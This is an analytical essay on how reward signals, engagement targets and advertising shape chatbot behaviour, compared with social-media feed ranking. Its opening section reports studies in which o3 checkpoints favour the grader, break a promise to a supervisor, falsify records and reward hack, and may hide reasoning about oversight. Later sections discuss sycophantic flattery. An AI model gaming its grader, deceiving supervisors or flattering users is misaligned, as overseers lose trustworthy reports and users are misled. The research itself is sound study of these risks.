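The best evidence that some models represent what will earn a reward comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse the two styles. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model isn't merely guessing what its developer wants, because in the documents OpenAI's leadership prefers the other style.

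They applied this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, all from reinforcement learning aimed at capability, without safety training. Later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues then tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool.

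| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the model believed about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. On two of the coding evaluations, the rise was smaller and less certain. None of these figures are for the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training.

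Learning to cheat can also strengthen the tendency. The researchers tested two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to reward hack. On one choice of coding style, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

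Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward in training.

This evidence supports the claim that some models represent what will earn a reward and act on it, at least on tasks that resemble their training. It doesn't establish that they want reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that uses approval to protect another goal.

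Attention to the grader doesn't have to come with a generally bad character. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that o3 reasoned more and more about scoring and oversight during the same stage of training. The researchers also ran some of Anthropic's tests for emergent misalignment and found no sign of it, although the model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking in that period.

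### What this means for engagement and growth

A chatbot can raise user engagement without representing engagement. Chai's reward model only picked among the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot couldn't learn what kept people coming back. Similarly, a candidate model doesn't learn anything when a company chooses to release it for its high retention.

The number of daily active users can't be used to score a single reply, so a model is more likely to learn what its graders like, and engagement may have influenced the graders. But pretraining data includes text about AI developers' businesses, and the method used on o3 could test whether this matters. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader rewards long conversations and users prefer short ones, and another on documents saying that the grader rewards short conversations and users prefer long ones. They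 could then compare how often each copy adds a question to an answer that is already complete.

Release tests complicate this further because they select for models that look good on them. In an invented example, 70 of 100 candidate models are honest, 25 flatter everyone and 5 flatter only when they see no sign of a test. A sycophancy test that catches all 25 open flatterers leaves 75 candidates, including the five it can't detect. If flattery also brings users back, a company that releases the remaining candidate with the highest user retention is more likely than chance to pick one of those five. Five in 100 may be far too many, but OpenAI points to the same pressure in practice, since companies turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests and then adjust their models to score better on them.

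Good results after further training are hard to interpret for the same reason. In OpenAI's test of falsifying records, the late o3 checkpoint took the dishonest option in 95% of samples, compared with under 1% for the released model. Reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 55% of samples to about 3%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

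Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that reveals some motives. Developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, even though the developers will then retrain it. A model that mainly wants to be released should refuse, as an honest model would.

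## Growth, advertising and subscriptions as sources of objectives

A company's finances can shape a model's behaviour even if the model has no information about them, because the company chooses the training rewards and release tests and has reason to prefer ones that bring in money. Which behaviour brings in money depends on who pays and for what. Chatbot companies earn money from advertising, from consumers' monthly subscriptions, and from businesses, many of which pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes.

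### What a long conversation is worth

Suppose a question takes five exchanges to settle (an exchange is one message and one reply), but a chattier model would stretch it to twenty. Each exchange costs the company 0.2 cents to run. An ad-funded chatbot shows an ad under every fifth reply and earns 3 cents per ad. A subscriber pays $20 a month regardless of use, and a business customer pays 1 cent per exchange. All these figures are invented.

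| Source of revenue | Profit from 5 exchanges | Profit from 20 exchanges | Effect of stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 2 cents | 8 cents | +6 cents |
| Flat subscription | −1 cent | −4 cents | −3 cents |
| Per-use sales | 4 cents | 16 cents | +12 cents |

The subscription row leaves out the monthly fee, which is the same either way.

An ad-funded company has reason to favour a model that keeps people talking, because it can show more ads in a longer conversation. But its revenue also depends on what people talk about. If advertisers would pay 30 cents to reach someone choosing a mattress and 5 cents to reach someone discussing poetry, one ad in a short conversation about mattresses earns more than four ads in a long one about poetry. The company therefore also has reason to favour a model that turns conversations towards things people can buy.

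Under a flat subscription, revenue depends on whether customers renew, and extra exchanges only add to costs. The most profitable subscribers are therefore those who renew every month but rarely use the product. At $20 a month, if 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. Cutting cancellations to 4% raises that to 25 months and $500. The extra $100 would cover the cost of prolonging more than 3,000 conversations. Subscriptions therefore favour whatever stops people cancelling, which includes good answers, but also a manner people grow attached to or a memory of their lives that a rival's chatbot would lack.

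Per-use sales reward length most in this example, which is a problem for the common view that business customers keep a developer honest. Seeing the bill protects these customers, but stretching a conversation quadruples the profit on it, so stretching raises total profit unless it drives away more than three quarters of the business. Customers will notice the padding if they compare the cost of a finished job across suppliers, but may not if they compare only the price per word. Selling to businesses does weaken one incentive to flatter, because the employer who pays isn't the person being flattered.

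### OpenAI's stated policy

In August 2025, when ChatGPT carried no ads, OpenAI argued that subscriptions align its interests with its users', because people who find ChatGPT helpful will want it to do more and will subscribe "for the long haul". It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. By the arithmetic above, such reminders cost a subscription business little and may save it money, so they would be stronger evidence of restraint from a company that sold ads.

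The argument works for customers who would notice and leave if ChatGPT stopped helping them. It works less well for GPT-4o's most devoted users, who wanted to keep paying for a model that OpenAI considered too flattering.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids OpenAI's models to pursue revenue for the company or upgrade sales as goals. Neither users nor outside developers can override this rule. In one example, a user on the free plan is wondering whether to upgrade, but is short of money and mostly needs quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Replying "You should definitely upgrade!" would break the rule.

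That rule covers the model's aims. A model that gives no weight to OpenAI's revenue could still flatter subscribers into renewing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes the same section as a commitment about the company's own intentions. OpenAI says it means to optimise responses for users' benefit, and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site", though this requires someone to judge which time is beneficial. The post also acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach them to break it.

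### Growth before advertising

The most direct claim that growth targets affected OpenAI's training comes from The Information, a technology news site. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, which summarises its report, engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training, even though OpenAI was supposed to keep research separate from the rest of the company. The goal was to get people to log in daily rather than weekly or monthly, and some staff objected. The Decoder connects this to the way ChatGPT often ends an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next.

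A staff memo from October 2025 set a target for daily users, which independently supports the claim that daily use was a goal. The claim about post-training is harder to assess because "engagement metrics" could mean a reward that predicts whether people will return, or A/B tests between finished candidates. The Information counted about 630 former Meta employees among OpenAI's 3,000 staff, and an internal task force asked employees whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta". This may help explain where OpenAI's ideas about growth came from, but it isn't evidence of what engineers rewarded in training.

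On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that his memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that OpenAI also postponed health and shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Faced with stronger rivals, OpenAI put off a new source of revenue to make its main product more attractive, then announced less than seven weeks after the code red that ads were coming. The delay still served its commercial interests, because a company needs users before it can sell them subscriptions or show them ads.

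By then OpenAI had missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that the company missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, and that it was struggling with subscriber cancellations. These problems call for different qualities in a model: broad appeal to win new consumers, reliable work to win back businesses, and something subscribers would miss to prevent cancellations.

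### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

Altman had long been wary of advertising. In 2024 he called its combination with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre attributes his change of mind to money, citing internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles:

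- Advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are labelled and kept separate.
- Advertisers never see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid ads.
- OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience above revenue.

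The last principle covers how long people stay but not how often they come back. A company could follow it exactly and still work hard to increase daily users, and more visits would give it more chances to show ads.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan. *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's announcement, says the system chooses ads based on the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. The system shows no ads near discussions of health, mental health or politics, so a long conversation about despair brings in no ad revenue directly. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. This makes commercial sense because each message costs OpenAI money, and a free user who sees no ads brings in none.

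In late March OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Such measures could detect a sudden loss of trust but would be much worse at detecting a gradual change in the answers that users didn't notice.

Ads give the developer a second customer, the advertiser, whose interests differ from the user's. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post by dfewer for the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, warns that a model could serve the advertiser through framing or omission, which no label on an ad would reveal. OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence its models' answers, which rules this out if the company keeps its promise. But advertising could affect the model even if no ad influenced an individual answer.

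Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two candidate models, neither of which has any information about advertisers, and one happens to mention products more often. Its conversations will match more ads and earn more money. If the release decision takes ad revenue into account, OpenAI will tend to choose that model, and advertising will have shaped every later answer by determining which model writes it. The five principles don't cover whether ad revenue counts in release decisions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants regulators to require strict separation between the ad optimisation and alignment teams, but this would do little if an executive above both teams chose the model that earned more.

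Outsiders could test part of the promise by asking the same questions on plans with and without ads, or in different countries as ads arrive. OpenAI expanded in stages, planning pilots first in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and later in five more countries. If answers mentioned products more often where ads were running, that would be evidence that ads influence answers. But if everyone gets the same model, the comparison would miss the effect of choosing a more commercial candidate model, because that effect would appear everywhere at once.

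The boundary between answers and advertising may also become less clear. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, wrote in the January announcement that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before deciding whether to buy. It's hard to say what would count as an independent answer in a conversation that an advertiser has paid to start.

### How much the ads bring in

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising had reached an annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. OpenAI pitched ChatGPT to advertisers as a place where people come with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. This is closer to selling search ads than to selling users' time, so the risk of ChatGPT steering users towards purchases is at least as large a concern as the risk of it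 prolonging conversations. Days earlier, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Weak results could increase the pressure on OpenAI to give advertisers a more prominent place.

The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 that autumn. ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though the $3 billion figure may be a seasonal peak.

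Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. Even if ads earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from their first day through August, $2 billion from then until Cyber Monday and $3 billion through December, they would bring in about $1.3 billion in 2026, under 4% of the $35 billion that OpenAI has projected for the year. The latest rate, $3 billion, comes to about $2.70 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. An American on the Go plan pays that much in ten days. For now, OpenAI gains far more by persuading someone to subscribe than by showing them ads for longer.

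Companies plan around the revenue they expect, however, and ads were growing quickly. In December 2026 Brockman's memo also made revenue OpenAI's main measure, less than a year after the company promised to put trust and user experience above revenue. The measure is partly compatible with the promise because it includes future revenue, which would fall if people stopped trusting ChatGPT. They conflict when a change raises revenue but harms users in a way they don't notice.

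### Hitzig's argument

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ad test began. Hitzig explained why in a New York Times essay, which the Indian news site DT Next republished. Hitzig doesn't object to advertising as such, since AI is expensive to run and ads can help pay for it.

Hitzig argues that people have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no ulterior agenda. Advertising that draws on those confidences could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent. Under OpenAI's principles, which address part of this concern, advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and ads stay away from sensitive subjects. But OpenAI itself uses past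 chats to choose ads unless the user turns this off, and Hitzig is concerned about how the company uses those chats as well as who else can read them.

Hitzig then argues that the rules won't last. Hitzig expects the first ads to probably follow them, but says OpenAI is building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", and compares this to Facebook, whose early promises on privacy didn't last. OpenAI says that its commitment to users won't change, and wrote that answers will "always" remain independent and that there will always be an ad-free option. dfewer is therefore wrong to reply that the principles describe only the present and include no promises about the future. The stronger objection is that no outside body can hold the company to those words. Ten months of ads are also too few to test Hitzig's prediction, which is about what happens once the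 company depends on ads.

Hitzig suggests that the erosion may already have begun, citing reports that OpenAI optimises for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". This is the weakest step in the argument, because the flattery and the daily-user target both came before the ads and so can't be effects of advertising revenue. The target may not breach the company's principles either, since they forbid, as Hitzig describes them, only maximising engagement solely to sell more ads, and OpenAI could have wanted daily users for other reasons. But the reports do show that OpenAI was willing to pursue engagement before it had advertisers, which is a reason to doubt that it would hold back once it had them.

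SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports Altman's public argument that ads bring AI to people who can't afford a subscription. He was responding to a rival's commercial, not to Hitzig. Hitzig agrees that access matters and notes that top plans cost $200 to $250 a month, but thinks the choice between excluding people and manipulating them is a false one.

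The essay offers three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to do work people once did could pay a surcharge to subsidise everyone else. A board that includes users' representatives could have binding authority over how the company uses conversations for advertising. Or an independent trust or cooperative could control the data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does for its members' health records. The surcharge would need to raise $3 billion a year to replace the ads at their December rate, which is large but not absurd beside $35 billion in revenue. A company that imposed it alone would lose customers to cheaper rivals. The American telecoms fund for rural and low-income households, one of Hitzig's precedents, avoids this problem because the government makes all telecoms companies contribute.

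### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, when *Claude is a space to think* promised no ads beside Claude's answers and no paid influence on them. It argues that if a user mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have reason to look for something to sell. It adds that even ads kept apart from the answers would give the company an incentive to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often, when the most useful conversation might be a short one.

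Anthropic's definition of engagement therefore covers frequency, which OpenAI's fifth principle leaves out. Claude's constitution, the document that guides its training, similarly asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because they do us good, not out of compulsion.

Anthropic also used the pledge as marketing, promoting it with a Super Bowl commercial that mocked ads in chatbots. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that advertising could become the main difference between AI brands. Hitzig points out that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, so giving up ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic has also kept the option of changing its policy, and has promised to explain its reasons if it does.

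Anthropic overstates its case when it writes that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Its subscription business benefits from anything that prevents cancellation, and it earns more from longer answers when developers pay by the amount of text. These incentives may be less troublesome than an advertiser's, but a company that denies them is less likely to check for their effects.

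### Does the business model determine behaviour?

Much of the engagement-seeking behaviour at OpenAI came before ads, whereas it should have appeared or increased afterwards if advertising had caused it. HH, the goal of daily logins and the follow-up suggestions all date from 2025, and ads began in February 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to use fewer teasers, although ads had just made each extra message from a free user more valuable.

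Competition is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's pursuit of users than a plan to gather an audience and sell it later. The "Code Orange" message in October and the "code red" in December both described pressure from rivals, and in the second OpenAI postponed advertising. OpenAI was considering ads in late 2025, but the theory that it was gathering an audience to sell is very hard to refute, since a critic could say the same of any company that wants more users.

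Companies with similar businesses also behave differently. The five commercial companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested all sell companionship and entertainment to consumers, yet the worst was more than four times as likely as the best to respond manipulatively when a user said goodbye. Each company either decided how its chatbot should handle a goodbye or failed to decide.

Models built without a commercial motive can also flatter people. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, both from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, scored high for validating users. Some of this tendency may come from training text written by commercial models. Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships, even though Claude has never carried ads.

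The source of revenue seems to have more influence on what a company measures. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, measured how often and how much people used its characters, while Cursor, which sells a coding tool, measured whether programmers kept its edits. But the products differ as much as the businesses do. Conversation is harder to check than code, so Meta might have measured engagement even if it sold no ads.

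ChatGPT and Claude are a better comparison, since both are general assistants but only ChatGPT carries ads. Researchers could put the same questions to both every few months and count product mentions, needless closing questions and flattering answers. If these became more common in ChatGPT than in Claude as ChatGPT's ad revenue grew, Hitzig's argument would look much stronger. If they rose or fell similarly in both assistants, shared training methods or competition would be a better explanation.

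Competition can also protect users, because people who dislike a chatbot can switch to another. This works best for faults they can see, such as an intrusive ad, a price rise or excessive praise for a plan to open a cereal café. It works poorly for subtler flattery, which made people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment more willing to use the chatbot again.

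## The comparison with social media

Hitzig's warning about ChatGPT drew on what happened at Facebook. Comparisons like this rely on the familiar story that social media companies optimised for engagement and left their users angrier, more divided and less happy. Good evidence supports only parts of that story. Chatbots also differ from social media in ways that matter for the comparison.

### How a feed ranks posts

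A feed is the list of posts that a social media platform shows a user. Software picks them from thousands of possibilities by predicting how the user will react to each one, multiplying each prediction by a weight, and adding up the results:

score = *w*₁ × chance of a like + *w*₂ × chance of a comment + *w*₃ × expected viewing time + …

The posts with the highest scores appear first. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

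The weights a social media feed gives to likes and comments determine what people see. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's baby photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For an angry post about immigration, the chances are 5% and 4%. If a like and a comment each count for one point, the photo scores 0.21 and the angry post 0.09. If a comment counts for more than five points, the angry post scores higher. These probabilities are invented, but Facebook made a similar change in January 2018, when it began to favour "meaningful social interactions", by which it meant exchanges between people rather than passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal described internal documents in which a like earned one point and a substantial comment earned 30. With those weights, the baby photo would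 score 0.50 and the angry post 1.25. The newspaper also reported that Facebook's own researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage.

YouTube had changed its main proxy six years earlier, in 2012, from clicks to watch time. Favouring clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Cristos Goodrow, one of YouTube's engineering executives, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the drop because it thought watch time was closer to what viewers valued. Critics then accused the new system of leading people to ever more extreme videos. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so the recommendations may deserve less blame than they got.

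### What ranking did on Twitter

The effect of ranking is hard to separate from people's own choices, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, therefore compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in a random order.

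The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | n/a | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | n/a | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

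If anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site, yet readers said they wanted fewer political tweets like the ones it had picked. They did slightly prefer the ranked tweets overall.

The team had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that bring people back, and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, so testing for retention didn't protect them from unpleasant content.

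Ranking posts by what people say they want also had problems. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant had rated most worth seeing. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The pool contained only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. Still, the result is a warning for chatbot developers who hope to replace clicks with considered opinions, because some people want agreement even after reflection.

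### The 2020 election experiments

These effects appeared immediately after people read each tweet. To look for lasting effects, Andrew Guess and others worked with Meta during the 2020 American election. For three months, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the opposing party compared with their own. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. Those people saw less political news, but their beliefs and opinions didn't detectably change.

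These large randomised experiments count against the claim that feed ranking is a major cause of political hostility, but they don't rule it out. Three months is short compared with the years people had already spent on Facebook, and Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed may have been milder than usual. Milli and colleagues add that the experiments couldn't detect changes in what people write. A user who switched to a chronological feed still read posts by people who had learned what the ranking rewards.

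Ranking by engagement gives authors a reason to invest in quality, because good posts hold attention, but also a reason to use tricks such as clickbait. In game theory models of this competition, posts with more tricks also tend to have higher quality, and Twitter data fit that pattern. In these models, making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people read. One explanation is that annoying tricks drive readers away unless the post is good enough to make up for them, so authors who use fewer tricks can keep readers with lower-quality posts. Under some conditions, readers would be better off with posts picked at random than with posts ranked by engagement.

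### When people choose what they don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could make this mistake even if it had no interest in profit. Greed is a common explanation because platforms earn more when people stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the host can't tell the difference from how much the guest eats.

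Their model treats a person as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one that thinks ahead. Each item in the feed is worth *v* on average to the thoughtful self, who could get *W* by doing something else. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability *q*. Once that self has had enough, the person would like to leave, but each item triggers an impulse to continue with probability *p*, which the researchers call moreishness. The averages are

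net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers those viewed on impulse. If the net benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, invented values, moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per session | Net benefit |
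|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

If a platform raised *p* step by step, sessions would double in length and then the user would quit without warning. The platform could instead leave *p* at zero and raise *q* to 0.9 by finding posts that stay interesting for longer. In this best case, sessions would grow from 5 items to 10, just as in the worst case, but the net benefit would also rise to 10.

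Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial only if it is more moreish, or if it keeps people interested for longer while giving them less per item. In their example of the second case, someone who wants to pair headphones with a phone has to watch four poor videos instead of one good one. A chatbot can add moreishness by following a complete answer with a teaser, and it can stretch a task by answering in instalments, which lowers the value of each reply. The researchers also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value.

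The model is theoretical, and it assumes that the thoughtful self's wishes are the ones that count. In the model, the impulsive self prolongs visits but the thoughtful self decides whether to make them, so whether people come back is a better guide to their interests than how long they stay. That supports OpenAI's reasoning about return visits, but only if people judge correctly what a visit is worth, as the model assumes they do. Flattery undermines this assumption, because someone who believes false praise overestimates the value of the conversation. A person who scrolls past midnight usually knows it was a mistake, whereas many participants who talked to Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot thought it was being objective.

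### Six differences

A social media feed can only choose among posts that somebody has already written. If nobody has posted a convincing argument that you were right to shout at your sister, the feed can't show you one, but a chatbot can write it in seconds using details you have just supplied. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* makes a similar point about advertising, comparing the two to reading a textbook and talking with its author. This ability to write for each user makes the problem worse with chatbots than with feeds. Williams and colleagues' model encouraged 2% of simulated users to take drugs and gave the rest sensible advice, which a feed could do only if both kinds of post existed.

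Posts on social media are mostly public, while conversations with chatbots are mostly private. This makes chatbots better for public argument but worse for someone who is losing touch with reality. Privacy removes much of what people dislike about social media. In a conversation with ChatGPT, users don't collect likes, face pile-ons from strangers or compare their lives with other people's holiday photos. The hostility that Milli and colleagues measured comes from people writing about opponents to an audience, and it has no close equivalent in a private chat. But privacy also removes the bystanders who might object. A false claim in a public post may attract corrections, but when ChatGPT told the accountant that he was living in a simulation, no one else was in the conversation.

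Social media has millions of authors, and the platform controls none of them. Facebook could show a politician's angry post to fewer people, but it couldn't make the politician write a calmer one. OpenAI controls the model that writes every reply, and could roll back HH in about a day. On balance, this makes the chatbot case better because one company can find and fix a fault, though a fault also reaches everyone at once. Training can also take the place of competing authors by trying many ways of writing and keeping those that score well. Composer's trick with broken commands emerged this way, without any human looking for one.

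Social media feeds have had a much stronger feedback loop than chatbots. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts in half an hour gives the platform 200 observations of what held their attention, and the next screen can already reflect them. A chatbot user who asks five questions may rate none of the answers, and the model's weights stay the same until the next release. Those weights are also shared by all users, while a feed adapts to each person. These differences favour chatbots for now, but they are shrinking. OpenAI has asked ChatGPT users for millions of comparisons a day, ChatGPT's memory adapts replies to individuals without any training, and Cursor has shown that a company can retrain a model on users' behaviour every five hours.

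Chatbot companies also have less financial reason, at present, than social media companies to maximise the time people spend on their products. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in August 2026 that the company had put profit before safety by focusing on how often and for how long people used its products. He added that Meta makes no money from people who step away from them (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). A subscriber who steps away from ChatGPT for the weekend saves OpenAI money, and ads are still a small part of its income. The otherwise gloomy essay on ads in ChatGPT accepts that companies will have to build trust to keep people paying for premium plans. This advantage will last only as long as subscriptions and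 business customers bring in most of the revenue.

Outsiders can audit a chatbot's answers more easily than a social media feed, but it's harder for them to find out how those answers affect people, which matters more for judging harm. Anyone can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times without a company's permission, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11 models. Feeds are harder to test this way because they depend on each user's history, which is why Milli's team had to ask people to install a browser extension. But researchers can compare an optimised feed with a chronological one, whereas ChatGPT's replies have no unoptimised version to compare them with. Researchers can also collect millions of public posts, while almost nobody outside a company sees how its chatbot talks to a lonely person after three months of daily use.

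### Heavy use as cause or symptom

The OpenAI and MIT research that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes consisted of two studies. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), surveyed people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. It received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from "power users" who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, though only a minority of either group said so. The study also used software to classify more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Most contained little emotion, and a small group of users accounted for a large share of the emotional ones.

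The people who answered the survey may not be typical, because it was a pop-up they could ignore and it appeared only on the website, although the voice mode had started out on phones. The finding about concentration is more robust because it also appears in the conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* points out that a company that looked only at platform-wide averages might miss effects on so small a group.

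In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

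This result supports the comparison with social media most directly, but it comes from the part of the trial that wasn't randomised. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes. Most stopped near the minimum, with an average of 5.3 minutes, while the heaviest user averaged almost 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the explanation that people who were already lonelier simply talked for longer, but not the effect of changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without the extra use causing the loneliness.

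The results from the randomised part were less alarming. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for those who typed. Yet after adjusting for time spent, they were less lonely and less dependent than the people who typed. That adjustment could hide any harm the engaging voice does by keeping people talking longer. But the joint summary also reports that the engaging voice didn't lead to worse outcomes over the month than the neutral voice or text. This finding covers only four weeks of use by adults, most of whom used it for a few minutes a day.

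Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could have caused the drop.

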